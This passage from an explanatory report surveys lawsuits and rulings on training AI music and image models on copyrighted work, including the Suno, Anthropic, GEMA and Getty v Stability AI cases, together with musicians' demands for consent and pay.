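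Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over roughly half a million pirated books, or about $3,000 each. At that rate, Suno would owe about $180 million for the second case. This is only a rough guide, because the Suno case involves songs rather than books and a settlement reflects what both sides feared. The maximum still matters in negotiations, since even a small chance of owing more than the company is worth is a reason to settle. Complete Music Update's *Universal and Sony file amended Suno lawsuit* (2026) gave this explanation for the attempt to add recordings.

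### American rulings on AI training

The first American ruling on fair use and AI training data came on 11 February 2025, according to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training*. Ross Intelligence had trained a legal research tool on summaries from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. Judge Stephanos Bibas held that this was not fair use because Ross had built a competing product that could replace Westlaw. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, noted that the tool did not generate anything, the summaries were not very creative and the two products were unusually direct competitors. Suno is closer to Ross on that last point than a chatbot is, because it also offers the kind of thing it trained on.

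On 11 June 2026, Ross's appeal became the first on AI training and fair use to be argued in a federal appeals court. Ross conceded that "at some level" its product and Westlaw are the same to a user, according to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*.

Two California judges ruled on training generative AI with copyrighted work within two days of each other in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, William Alsup held that training Claude on books was fair use and called it "spectacularly" transformative, partly because Claude's output did not resemble the books. But he held separately that Anthropic's downloading of millions of pirated copies to build a permanent library was not fair use. Anthropic settled before a trial on damages.

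In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer but thought that training without permission would usually be illegal. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, attributes Meta's win to "poor lawyering" by the authors who sued, who presented too little evidence of harm to their market. Chhabria separated downloading from training less sharply than Alsup did, and judged Meta's pirated downloads by their purpose. A claim that Meta had also shared pirated files with others remained open.

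If Saylor follows Alsup on this point, Suno could win on training and still lose over how it got the recordings. But YouTube differs from a pirate library because the record companies put much of their music there themselves, and anyone may listen to it. Suno's copying looks more like taping a broadcast on a huge scale than buying stolen goods, so it isn't obvious that *Bartz* applies even if Suno did break the cipher.

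### Where the Napster ruling helps each side

The Ninth Circuit's 2001 decision binds federal judges in California but not Judge Saylor in Massachusetts, though he can still use it as a guide. The table compares how the courts applied the four fair use factors to Napster's users with each side's arguments about AI training.

| Factor | Napster's users in 2001 | AI training, for the developer | AI training, for the record companies |
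|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The same songs in a new format | A model that makes new music | A commercial product that competes with the music it copied |
| Nature of the work | Creative | Creative, but the model learns styles, which nobody owns | Creative |
| Amount taken | Whole songs, which users kept | Whole songs, but the public hears none of them | Whole songs, by the million |
| Effect on the market | Lost CD sales and harm to paid downloads | No song generated replaces a particular recording | Generated songs compete for listeners, and developers already pay for licences |

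The first and third fair use factors help Suno most. Napster's users got complete songs, changed only in format, whereas Suno turns recordings into something quite different and doesn't distribute them. A fan could have got Dale Moss's recording of "Tuesday Ferry" from Napster but can't get it from Suno.

The fourth factor is better for the record companies. The Ninth Circuit protected the market for paid downloads when that market had barely begun. Today Universal and Sony can point to developers that already pay to use music, which is better evidence of a market than they had against Napster.

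Suno's best reply is that this reasoning is circular. An owner can lose a licence fee only if the developer needed a licence, and the court has to decide whether it did. Napster's judges did not face this problem because nobody doubted that selling downloads was the owners' business. Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count lost training fees as harm, but Bibas counted the effect on a possible market for training data, as Ohio State University Libraries explain in their guide to AI and copyright. The difference seems to depend on the first factor. Bibas thought Ross's use had no new purpose, so charging for it was a normal part of the owner's market, while Alsup and Chhabria thought training was transformative.

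The record companies may do better with the market dilution argument, which concerns the harm done by the volume of generated songs. Chhabria took it seriously and mentioned songs among the works at risk, while Alsup dismissed it by comparing training with teaching schoolchildren to write. PayAuthors reports that Universal and Sony cite figures from the streaming service Deezer, where AI tracks made up more than half of new uploads in July 2026. Uploads are weak evidence of lost income, so the labels will need to show that people listen to AI songs instead of theirs.

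The 2001 decision also gives little support to anyone who objects to the majors' power over licences. Beezer's reasons for refusing Napster a court-set royalty would also let Universal refuse Suno a licence, unless Suno can prove copyright misuse or doesn't need permission.

### The lyrics cases

On 28 August 2026, three days after Stability AI announced the majors' investment, Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell sued Anthropic. They say Anthropic copied tens of thousands of compositions they own to train Claude and reproduced them in its output. They also sued two of Anthropic's founders, Dario Amodei and Benjamin Mann, just as publishers had once sued Eileen Richardson along with Napster.

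Two of the four claims concern torrenting, a way of downloading files in pieces from other people's computers. Music Business Worldwide's *Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell sue Anthropic in multi-billion dollar lawsuit* (2026) reports allegations that Mann downloaded at least five million pirated books this way in 2021 and that Anthropic staff downloaded two million more in 2022. The publishers also accuse Anthropic of removing the information that identifies a song's owner, and they want up to $25,000 for each removal as well as the usual $150,000 per work.

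Anthropic replied that training is transformative fair use and cited *Bartz*, according to Fortune (2026). That ruling supports Anthropic on training but not on the pirated library, which is probably why the publishers emphasize torrenting, the part of any AI case that most resembles Napster.

It was the fifth music copyright suit against Anthropic. In the oldest, filed in 2023, Universal's publishing company and two other publishers asked Judge Eumi Lee to rule that Anthropic had infringed the lyrics of 499 songs (PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026)). Anthropic asked her to find fair use and said that users, not the company, cause any lyrics to appear in Claude's answers (PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026)). Napster also said its users did the copying, but its servers never held the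 songs, whereas Claude generates the text of its answers.

It has been hard to tell which way Lee leans. In March 2025 she refused to order Anthropic to restrict its training data while the case continued, although the RIAA had argued that "pirate" services used to make the same appeals to innovation (TorrentFreak's *Anthropic Scores Preliminary Victory in AI-Copyright Clash Against Music Companies*). At a hearing on 21 October 2026 she suggested that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use (Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*). Nine days later she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" (Law360's *I Can't Get An Answer*). On 4 November a California judge dismissed the publishers' separate suit over more than 20,000 songs but let them amend it (Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*).

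German law has no general fair use rule, but it allows automated analysis of lawfully accessible works unless the rights holder has reserved that right. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled for GEMA, the German collecting society for composers and publishers, against OpenAI. The court held that a model that has memorised lyrics contains a copy of them, and that the exception for automated analysis does not cover this. The decision contradicts Suno's description of a model as a store of patterns, at least for works the model can reproduce.

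The same court ruled on 31 July 2026 in GEMA's case against Suno, which concerned six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". According to CMS (2026), GEMA had entered each song's title and original lyrics with a musical style but no melody, and said the results closely resembled the originals. Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* explains that both sides agreed Suno had trained on the songs and bypassed YouTube's cipher to obtain them. In Massachusetts, Suno denies that its downloading was illegal, and the effect of the cipher is still in dispute.

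### Whether forgiveness worked "for everyone else"

The main historical argument for building first and settling later is Lemley's remark that Napster's approach worked very well "for everyone else". He meant users and eventually the content industry, "which is making record profits" (The Washington Post, *Napster reunion spotlights a giant leap in tech company rule-breaking*, 2025).

He is plainly right about users, who can now hear most recorded music for a monthly fee or free with advertisements. The results for record companies are more mixed. American recorded music revenue was about $14.6 billion in 1999, roughly $7 billion in 2014 and $17.7 billion in 2024, according to the RIAA. After inflation, the 2024 figure is only about two-thirds of the 1999 figure. Profits may have recovered better than revenue, because streaming a song costs less than making and shipping a CD.

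The music industry had about fifteen bad years before streaming grew. Record shops closed, and musicians whose best years fell in that period did not get them back. Some of this was probably avoidable. According to internal documents described by Slashdot, Napster's backers had warned that if it failed, decentralised services would take its audience and offer the labels nothing. That is more or less what happened, so the labels might have lost less by licensing Napster.

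The recovery also depended on Napster losing in court. If the judges had allowed its service, Spotify would have had to compete with a free, legal source of the same songs, and the labels would have had much less to sell. The history supports breaking the rules only where somebody later enforces them and the two sides reach a deal. It lends weaker support to Suno's legal position, under which a developer would never have to pay for training.

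Suno has followed Lemley's pattern anyway. It trained without permission, grew, and settled with Warner. In August 2026 it signed a licence with BMG that also settles its past use of BMG's works. Napster never reached such deals with most of its opponents. Suno has had more time, since no court has ordered it to stop, and more money to offer. Whether Universal and Sony will settle too probably depends on Saylor's ruling.

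### The company now called Napster

The present owners of the Napster name have criticised both unlicensed AI and the record companies. In *I'm the Napster CEO and I agree with Pinterest*, published in January, Acunto (2026) agreed with Pinterest's chief executive, Bill Ready, that the "Napster phase" of AI, in which developers take people's work without much thought about paying them, needs to end. He wrote that Napster's own AI agents pay the experts whose knowledge they use.

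His colleague Edo Segal was much less friendly to the music business when Napster launched an AI music app. MusicRadar's *We don't think that the future of music involves the labels anymore* takes its title from something he said. He called the old label model dead and criticised Suno and Udio for making deals that let the majors own users' data. He also defended the original Napster as a way for people to share CDs they had bought, an argument that failed in court because strangers got copies too.

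The two men don't quite contradict each other, since a company can pay musicians without dealing with record labels. Segal said the app would use "ethically trained" models that Napster licenses from other companies. But record companies own the copyright in most famous recordings, so a developer that wants to pay to train on them will usually have to deal with a label. Napster has also had trouble paying for music it had already licensed. Sony says the company owes it $9.2 million in streaming royalties.

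## Criticism of Stability AI's own copyright record

Stability AI trains its music models with permission, but it has never accepted that the law requires permission. Its own head of audio was one of the first people to object to that position. The company is defending three American lawsuits over images, and in October 2026 it argued in one of them that training an image model on copyrighted photographs was fair use. Suno makes the same argument about songs. Getting permission for music while claiming fair use for photographs leaves Stability AI open to the charge that it respects copyright only where the owners are powerful.

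### Ed Newton-Rex's resignation

Ed Newton-Rex, a choral composer, had worked on AI music for thirteen years when he left Stability AI in November 2023. He had founded Jukedeck, an early music generator, and sold it to TikTok's parent company. At Stability AI he led the team that built Stable Audio. *Stability AI's outgoing head of audio reckons GenAI is broken* (Smith, 2023) reported that the training data came from AudioSparx, a production music library, and that Stability AI agreed to share revenue in return.

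Newton-Rex resigned soon after Stability AI sent the US Copyright Office a 23-page response to its request for public comments on AI. His *Why I just resigned from my job in generative AI* quotes a line from the first page of that response, where the company called AI development an "acceptable, transformative, and socially-beneficial use of existing content" that fair use protects. Complete Music Update's *Tech companies insist training AI models with existing content is fair use* (2023) quotes a version of the sentence that refers specifically to "training AI models".

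Newton-Rex's legal objection was based on the fourth fair use factor. Generative models can produce work that competes with the work they trained on, so he didn't see how the training could be fair use. His argument is close to what the Copyright Office later called market dilution.

He also objected on moral grounds, which don't depend on what the courts decide. Creators rely on copyright for their income, and companies worth billions were using their work without asking to build products that might replace them. He told the BBC, in *AI chief quits over 'exploitative' copyright row*, that this was "exploitative", but stressed that his criticism applied to every developer who took this view, not just his employer. In his letter, he credited Stability AI with a more nuanced position than some of its competitors.

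Emad Mostaque, then chief executive, publicly thanked him and linked to the submission, saying it explained why "fair use supports creative development", according to City AM's *Stability AI exec leaves amid concerns over ‘fair use’ disagreement*.

Newton-Rex wanted developers to get creators' consent in exchange for an upfront payment, a share of revenue, equity or some other agreed terms. He admitted that his arrangement for Stable Audio would not work for everybody. But it showed that Stability AI could build a music generator with permission, at a time when the company was telling the government that permission wasn't necessary.

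### Getty Images in the United Kingdom

Getty Images licenses photographs to newspapers, advertisers and other businesses. In 2023 it sued Stability AI in London, alleging that the company had copied millions of pictures from its websites to train Stable Diffusion. English law has no equivalent of fair use, so a ruling on the training could have been very damaging. But Getty dropped that claim near the end of the trial in June 2025. The High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025) lists three claims that it gave up:

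- The training claim, because Getty had no evidence that the training took place in the UK.
- The claim about the images that Stable Diffusion generated, because Stability AI had blocked the prompts that produced Getty's examples.
- A claim about its rights in its database, which depended on the other two.

Getty was left with its trade mark claims and a claim of secondary copyright infringement. British law treats an imported article as an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty said this covered Stable Diffusion, which people in the UK could download. Getty accepted that the model contained no copies of its pictures, so it had to argue that something can be an infringing copy without containing a copy.

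Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected Getty's claim that Stability AI's model was an infringing copy on 4 November 2025. Engadget's *UK High Court sides with Stability AI over Getty in copyright case* quotes her conclusion that a model which "does not store or reproduce any copyright works" is not an infringing copy. The model's weights had never held Getty's pictures. Sidley's *The UK’s First Copyright vs. AI Decision* explains that using infringing copies to make something doesn't make the result an infringing copy.

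Some of the judge's other findings were less favourable to Stability AI. According to Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, she saw evidence that Getty's pictures were in the training data and held that downloads in the UK counted as imports. She also found that if the model had been an infringing copy, Stability AI would have known or had reason to know it, partly because staff had discussed how often Getty's watermark appeared. Getty won part of its trade mark claim over generated images that carried its watermarks.

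Both sides claimed victory. Stability AI said the judgment "ultimately resolves the copyright concerns that were the core issue", according to Lewis Silkin's *A mark of progress* (2025). This was an overstatement, because the court never decided whether the training was lawful. In December, in the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), Smith dismissed the abandoned claims but required the order to explain that Getty had abandoned them, so that nobody could later suggest she had ruled on them.

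Smith also let Getty appeal on secondary infringement, because no court had considered the point before, but refused Stability AI permission to appeal on trade marks. Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, as Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* noted that week. The court does not seem to have ruled by early December. If Getty wins on the meaning of "infringing copy", Smith's findings about imports and knowledge would leave Stability AI with much less to argue. Even then, the court would not decide whether developers may train on pictures in the UK without permission.

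### Getty and the artists in the United States

The training probably took place in the United States, so American courts are more likely to decide whether it was legal. Getty filed its first American lawsuit in Delaware in 2023, and City AM cited an estimate that damages could reach $1.8 trillion. That is the $150,000 maximum per work multiplied by the 12 million pictures that Getty said Stability AI had taken. That estimate is even less realistic than the $9.15 billion figure in the Suno case.

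Getty filed a new case in California in August 2025. The following April, Judge Trina Thompson dismissed only a claim about false copyright information and let the rest proceed, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Getty Images Stability AI Ruling 2026* (2026). The two sides had until 19 October 2026 to try mediation, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Thompson sets scheduling order in Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025) reported, and neither seems to have announced a settlement. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Case Management and Scheduling Order* (2025) sets a jury trial for 18 January 2028.

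The artists' case began slightly earlier, in January 2023, when three artists, including the cartoonist Sarah Andersen, sued Stability AI, the image generator Midjourney and the art website DeviantArt. The case now has eight plaintiffs and an additional defendant, Runway, an AI company that worked on Stable Diffusion. The artists want to represent everyone whose work was used to train the models, which they estimate to be millions of people.

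Judge William Orrick has let two kinds of copyright claim against Stability AI go forward, including artists' claim that it infringed directly by copying their work for training. When he allowed this claim, he was sceptical of the artists' broader theory that every image from a model trained this way must infringe, according to Fenwick's *Artist’s Copyright Claim against Stability AI Moves Forward*.

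The other claim is induced infringement, or encouraging others to infringe. It resembles the contributory infringement claim against Napster. The artists say that Stable Diffusion can reproduce protected parts of their work and that Stability AI designed it that way. Stability AI calls any such copying a glitch. Orrick wrote that this would have to be decided on the evidence "at a later date", as VentureBeat's *Artists celebrate as copyright infringement case against AI image generators moves forward* reported. The artists have dropped their claims under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act.

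Finding that evidence has been slow. In a *Joint Case Management Statement* (2026), the artists' lawyers said Stability AI had given them about 100 terabytes of training data, in more than 260,000 files, with no guide to their contents. Stability AI replied that it had handed over the data as it normally kept it and that the artists had never properly requested a guide. Either way, a developer that meant to pay artists would need to know whose pictures it had used, and Stability AI doesn't seem to have organized its data to show that.

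The same document lists Mark Lemley among Stability AI's lawyers. He is the Stanford professor who said that Napster's approach had worked very well for everyone else. His account of that history may still be right, but his client Stability AI benefits when people see unlicensed copying that way.

The trial was due to start on 5 April 2027. But on 28 September 2026, Orrick postponed a hearing to 29 September 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). At that hearing he will consider whether the eight artists can represent the others and whether he can decide any of the case without a trial. A trial before 2028 therefore looks unlikely.

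### Whether the new management changed the policy

Stability AI has a reasonable answer to part of the criticism. It released Stable Diffusion almost two years before Parker and Akkaraju arrived, and has since retired every version at issue in the London case. They can't undo the earlier training, and they have to defend the lawsuits they inherited. The company has also used licensed data for Stable Audio since the first version.

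But the licensed audio also came before Parker and Akkaraju, so if they are not responsible for the old company's image models, they can't take much credit for its first music model either. Not all the owners are new, since Coatue, Thomas Laffont's investment firm, helped lead the funding round in 2022, only months after the release of Stable Diffusion.

Stability AI has continued to argue fair use under its new managers. In July 2026 EVOX Productions, which photographs cars, sued Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt. It alleged that they had used at least 100,000 of its pictures for training without permission, according to Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*. On 12 October the three companies asked the court to dismiss the case. They argued that the training was fair use, that EVOX had sued too late and that the generated images copied only a photographic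 "look", according to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026).

The argument about lateness is consistent with Stability AI's answer, since American copyright owners generally have three years to sue, so the disputed training must be fairly old. The fair use argument, which the companies made eight days after 24matins reported that Parker had promised to work within the rules, fits less well. Parker could reply that fair use is one of the rules, and he would be legally right, but his promise would then mean much less to a photographer than to a record company.

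A company's defence in court is only weak evidence of what its directors believe. Lawyers normally raise every plausible argument, and conceding fair use in one case would make the others very hard to win. Still, neither Parker nor Akkaraju seems to have publicly renounced the position that Stability AI gave the Copyright Office in 2023. Stable Audio had licensed training data from the start, so it isn't quite right to say that the company stopped relying on fair use in music. Stability AI still licenses music and defends unlicensed training on pictures, the combination Newton-Rex resigned over.

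A company can believe that the law lets it train for free and still pay for a licence, because it wants better data or better relations with musicians. Jenkins (2025), in *Copyright’s witching hour strikes as Universal Music Group announce licensing agreements*, observed that deals with Universal, Electronic Arts and the advertising group WPP were giving Stability AI a new reputation as a "responsible" partner. If "responsible" means training with permission, the word is hard to apply to the company's early image models, which were trained without permission.

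The majors also now own part of a company that is making the same fair use argument they want Suno to lose. In September 2026 a federal appeals court rejected Ross Intelligence's fair use defence, in a case where the RIAA had supported Thomson Reuters, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training* (2026). If Stability AI wins on fair use over pictures, Suno's lawyers will certainly cite the ruling. The majors would probably prefer a settlement, since their shares in Stability AI may fall in value if it loses.

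### Why music and pictures got different treatment

Stability AI treated music and pictures differently partly because of who was in charge. Newton-Rex told the BBC that licensing Stable Audio's training data was his decision. The company doesn't appear to have published its reasons for the difference, but the likely commercial ones all concern how much trouble the copyright owners could cause.

Three companies control most well-known recordings, so a music developer can at least find the people it needs to ask. Pictures have far more owners. Getty's collection alone comes from hundreds of thousands of photographers, and nobody could license every picture on the internet. This difference doesn't fully excuse training on unlicensed images, because Stable Audio didn't use all the world's music either. It started with one library, and Getty could have filled that role for pictures. Getty had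 hundreds of millions of captioned images, videos and illustrations, and licensing them was its business. In 2023 it launched its own image generator, developed with the chip company Nvidia and trained on its licensed collection. A licensed image model was therefore possible, although it might not have matched Stable Diffusion's range.

Anyone starting a music company in 2022 knew that record companies had sued Napster. Illustrators were not known for suing, and few of them could have paid for a case like Getty's. Each side had spent more than £7 million on the London lawsuit by December 2025, according to Hersey (2025) in *Getty granted appeal bid in UK AI images dispute but costs mount*. Getty could afford to sue, and did so within about six months of Stable Diffusion's release.

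Most listeners can recognise a familiar tune in seconds, and services such as Audible Magic can match recordings automatically. Suno's output closely resembled GEMA's songs, which helped convince the Munich court that the model had memorised them. *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (The Freelance, 2026) reported that the judges compared the model to an MP3, which also leaves out some of the sound but is still a copy. In London, Getty had conceded that Stable Diffusion stored no copies, which probably helps explain why the two courts reached opposite conclusions.

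Tracing a generated picture to one original is usually harder, especially when only the style is similar. But Stable Diffusion sometimes reproduced Getty's watermark, which strongly suggested that some of its training pictures came from Getty, though not which ones.

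## Musicians' objections: consent and pay

When Ed Newton-Rex left Stability AI, he wanted developers to get creators' consent. A licence from a record company may not include the musicians' consent, because the label usually owns the recording. Many musicians therefore object to licensed AI for much the same reason that the labels object to Suno. Annabella Coldrick, who runs the Music Managers Forum, a trade body for artists' managers, told Music Week that the rights were not the labels' to sell. She said managers had supported the labels when they demanded consent from AI companies, and now wanted the labels to get consent from artists.

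A performer who has signed away the copyright in a recording generally can't stop the label from licensing it for training, unless the contract says otherwise. Signing away that copyright doesn't necessarily give the label rights to the performer's voice or likeness.

### What musicians can refuse

Lucian Grainge told Universal's staff in October 2025 that the company would not license any model that uses an artist's voice or incorporates their existing songs into new ones without their consent, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Sir Lucian Grainge on UMG’s AI policy*. He did not promise to require consent for training. Complete Music Update's *Lucian Grainge says artist consent will be sought on AI deals* (2025) pointed out that Universal almost certainly needed consent in both cases anyway. Imitating a voice probably uses the artist's publicity rights, and most publishing contracts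 require the songwriter's approval for an adaptation.

Warner's promise has a similar gap. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno will be reading Robert Kyncl's new blog post very closely* quotes Kyncl offering artists an opt-in for any use of their "name, image, likeness, or voice" in new AI songs. Warner's settlement with Suno a few days later did not close the gap.

As of June 2026, the major labels were still not seeking general consent before licensing music for training, according to Complete Music Update's *As majors sign more and more AI deals, creator organisations come together* (2026). However, Planet Money's *The grueling fight over who profits from AI music* (2026) reports that Universal lets artists opt in or out of training. Both could be right if Planet Money meant only Universal's deal with Udio, which reportedly gives artists a choice.

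Some musicians say they don't get even a limited choice. On 22 June 2026, 31 organisations of artists, songwriters and managers published an open letter, *Artists And Songwriters Must Not Be Pressured Into AI Deals*. They said major labels and publishers were writing to tell musicians they would be "opted in to AI-related uses by default", which at best leaves musicians able to opt out.

Damon Krukowski, a musician who works on legislation for the labour group United Musicians and Allied Workers, doubts that even a proper opt-in would help much. Discussing Spotify's planned remix tool in On Point's *Should fans be able to alter the music they love using AI?*, he said that streaming brings in 84% of American recorded music revenue, so a professional who refuses streaming has left the market. Refusing the remix tool isn't quite comparable yet, because a musician can do that and stay on Spotify.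 The comparison would work better if streaming services started to favour songs that fans could remix.

The labels have a practical reason not to ask everyone. Tatiana Cirisano of MIDiA Research, a market research firm whose clients include Universal and Spotify, said on the same programme that one song may have five writers and two producers, not all of them signed to Universal. Getting agreement from every contributor to a few hundred songs for a remix tool is slow, and doing it for a million training recordings might be impossible. Asking only the main artist would be much easier, but the labels mostly don't do that either.

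Consent to training is also hard to take back. A remix service can remove Dale Moss from its list of artists, but a developer would have to train a new model to remove the influence of his recording. The organisations behind the open letter want labels to explain in advance how long permission lasts and how a musician can withdraw it.

### A share of the licence fee

A performer normally receives licence money through the recording contract, which gives the performer a percentage of the label's income. If the label paid an advance, it keeps the performer's royalties until they equal the advance.

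All the figures in this example are invented. Redwing Records licenses its catalogue for AI training at $1 million a year and attributes 1% of the fee, $10,000, to Moss's recordings. Moss may still have $3,000 of an old advance to pay off.

| Moss's royalty rate | His share of the $10,000 | Paid to him with no advance outstanding | Paid to him with $3,000 outstanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $2,000 | $2,000 | Nothing, and $1,000 remains outstanding |
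| 50% | $5,000 | $5,000 | $2,000 |

If Moss's share is 20% and the advance is outstanding, Redwing keeps the whole $10,000. It can still truthfully say that it shares AI income with its artists, because it has credited $2,000 to Moss's account.

Contracts often set a higher rate for licences to other companies than for sales, so an artist's share of AI income depends on which clause covers AI. Labels and artists have had the same dispute over downloads. In 2010 the Ninth Circuit held that Eminem's label owed his early producers half its income from downloads, the rate for licences, instead of the 12 to 20% it paid on records sold.

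Moss would also want to know how Redwing arrived at 1%. A fee for a whole catalogue isn't tied to particular songs, so Redwing has to divide it by some rule, perhaps equally or by streams. He can't check the result without seeing the licence.

None of this pays Janet Pruitt for the composition. IMPF, which represents independent publishers, and the European Composer and Songwriter Alliance want at least half of what each AI company pays the music industry to go to the composition's rightsholders, according to Complete Music Update's *Indie publisher trade body says members should reject AI deals*. It isn't clear how the majors will divide the money between their labels and publishers.

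Stability AI's best-documented deal to pay for training data is its revenue-sharing agreement with AudioSparx, though the amounts don't appear to be public. Making Scene's *The Labels Aren’t Fighting AI. They’re Buying Into It* reports that Stability AI has also used licensed material from Freesound, a website where people share sounds under licences that generally require no payment. A developer can therefore have permission to use every file without paying some of the people who made them.

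Less is known about the major labels. Music Business Worldwide's *Robert Kyncl tells WMG shareholders AI is music’s next growth engine* lists Stability AI among the platforms Warner has licensed, but Warner and Stability AI's joint announcement mentioned no catalogue licence. If there is a fee, neither company has said how large it is, how Warner divides it or whether Warner counts it against artists' advances.

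### Payment by use or influence

A service could instead pay musicians according to what its users do. This is fairly simple when a fan picks "Tuesday Ferry" and asks for a faster version, because the fan's choice identifies the song to pay for. Kyncl told Warner's staff in September 2026 that its artists and songwriters would share in revenue from Suno's more than two million paying subscribers. Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters* (2026) quotes him naming Stability AI among the partners whose future platforms would add to that income.

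Paying musicians for their influence is much harder when a user asks for a slow waltz without naming a song. Training on millions of recordings changes the same weights repeatedly, so no part of the finished model can be traced to Moss's recordings alone. Software can look for the training recordings that most resemble the new waltz, or estimate how the waltz would differ if the model had not been trained on Moss's recordings. But resemblance doesn't prove influence, and the estimates are rough for a large model.

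Kyncl favors paying by attribution rather than market share. In Music Business Worldwide's *Robert Kyncl talks Suno, AI, the value of music and more*, he argues that people making something with AI will ask for songs and artists they already know, as they do when they add music to an Instagram video. If so, most of the money would go to famous musicians. An unknown pianist whose waltz recordings helped train the model would get little, unless the developer could measure the influence of musicians whom users don't name.

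In the announcement of its agreement with Stability AI, Universal committed to helping develop AI products with "accurate attribution" and tools designed to compensate artists, but neither company described a method. Paying artists by use would also be difficult for Stable Audio 3.0, since Stability AI may not be able to count what people make with downloaded copies.

### A share of any gain on the shares

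Performers probably have the weakest claim to the majors' profits from Stability AI shares. A recording contract normally covers income from using the recordings, and profit on shares may not count as such income. Unless his contract mentions equity, Moss would depend on his label's goodwill, as artists largely did when Sony and Warner shared part of their Spotify gains.

A share of equity gains could be worth more to artists than the training fees. In the earlier invented example, Redwing bought 2% of a developer for $2 million and sold it for $20 million. If it gave its artists 20% of the $18 million gain and Moss got 1% of that, he would receive $36,000. That equals eighteen years of his $2,000 annual share of the training fee and would easily pay off his advance.

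Krukowski said on On Point that Spotify gave the majors shares "in exchange for a very bad deal for their artists". Since the shares came with licensing deals, the labels may have accepted lower royalties in return. The argument is weaker for Stability AI, because the majors probably paid cash for their shares. But Akkaraju also values the majors' connection to artists, which the artists make possible. No major seems to have promised them part of any gain.

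### The session musicians' lawsuit

Session musicians, who play on other people's records, often have no royalty agreement with the label. In the United States and Canada, many rely on a contract between the labels and their union, the American Federation of Musicians (AFM). The AFM sued Universal and Warner in June 2026 for licensing members' recordings to Suno and Udio without paying the musicians. Its amended complaint, filed on 24 July, names Warner Records and Atlantic as defendants alongside Universal, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US musicians’ union files amended lawsuit against Universal and Warner*.

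The union relies on a "new use" clause, versions of which have been in its contracts since the 1940s. According to the American Federation of Musicians' *Complaint and Jury Trial Demand*, a label that uses a recording made since January 1954 for a purpose outside the contract must pay the musicians what they would have earned had they originally recorded it for that purpose, under the union agreement for such work. The label must also tell the union which recordings it licensed, who played on them and who received them. The union says it has received neither the payments nor the information.

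The labels reply that the clause contains no pay scale for AI, so the two sides should settle the matter in contract talks. In mid-September, Houghton (2026) reported in *AFM Union Battles UMG and Warner Over AI Licensing Payouts* that Judge Edgardo Ramos was considering the labels' request to dismiss the case. Universal has also complained that the union sued during negotiations.

The missing pay scale is a problem for the AFM because the clause takes its rates from other agreements. But for some uses, such as video games, the contract gives musicians a percentage of the label's licensing revenue, and something similar could work for AI. The duty to identify the recordings doesn't seem to need a pay scale.

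Houghton writes that labels keep all the proceeds of these deals. This seems to conflict with Kyncl's promise about Suno's subscription revenue, but he mentioned only artists and songwriters, so the promise may not cover session players. The lawsuit doesn't concern Stability AI, but if the union wins, the same clause would presumably apply to any recordings the major labels license to Stability AI for training.

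### What musicians' organisations want

The 31 organisations asked labels and publishers for "No default opt-ins" and "No forced AI clauses" in new contracts. They also want to know what percentage of the revenue goes to the creator, the label and the AI company. Roberto Neri, who runs the Ivors Academy, a British association of songwriters and composers, told Music Week that songwriters need "a meaningful say in how their work is used".

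Many musicians want to avoid a repeat of the streaming deals, whose terms the major labels negotiated with Spotify. Juca Novaes, president of ALCAM, an alliance of Latin American music creators, said its members did not want AI payments "to repeat the unfair scenario of streaming", according to Fair Trade Music International's *World’s music creators unite in call for major label GenAI deal transparency*. The African Music Academy said creators had again been left out of the negotiations.

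Tiffany Red, a Grammy-winning songwriter, wrote "Replay" for Zendaya while signed to Universal. She told Planet Money that if an AI company had used the song and then settled with Universal, she would want to know what percentage she would get.

Organisations don't necessarily speak for every musician. Krukowski said his group had polled its members and takes no position on the technology itself, but he gave no figures. He added that he had never minded Napster, because he trusts fans more than companies. Christopher Wares, who teaches music business at Berklee College of Music, said on the same programme that some of his students would never use AI remix tools and others couldn't wait to try them. That is only an anecdote, but it suggests musicians disagree about AI more than the open letter implies.

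### Independent labels and songwriters

In June 2025, after Bloomberg reported that the major labels were discussing equity with AI companies, groups of independent songwriters and composers objected to what they called "closed-door meetings". Their statement, published in Fair Trade Music International's *Indie music creators led by SGA, SCL and MCNA demand fairness* (2025), rejected "the majors' same old exclusionary song & dance". Fourteen months later, all three major labels bought shares in Stability AI. Making a Scene, a site for independent musicians, compared the labels to suppliers who had started "buying a piece of the bakery" while musicians argued over the price of flour.

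Merlin held 1% of Spotify on behalf of independent labels, but none of the eleven investors that Stability AI named in August represents them. Stability AI is known to have used recordings by AudioSparx musicians, who were offered revenue but no shares. The major labels own part of the company, although it has not been confirmed to have used their recordings. They did, however, invest money and take a risk that the AudioSparx musicians did not.

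Independents were left out of the funding round but can still license their music to AI companies. Merlin signed with Udio in January 2026 and the publisher Kobalt followed in April, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge denies Sony Music bid to add over 30,000 recordings*. Independents may be more worried about price. Complete Music Update reports a fear that AI companies will have promised most of their licensing budgets to the majors before independent publishers and collecting societies finish negotiating.

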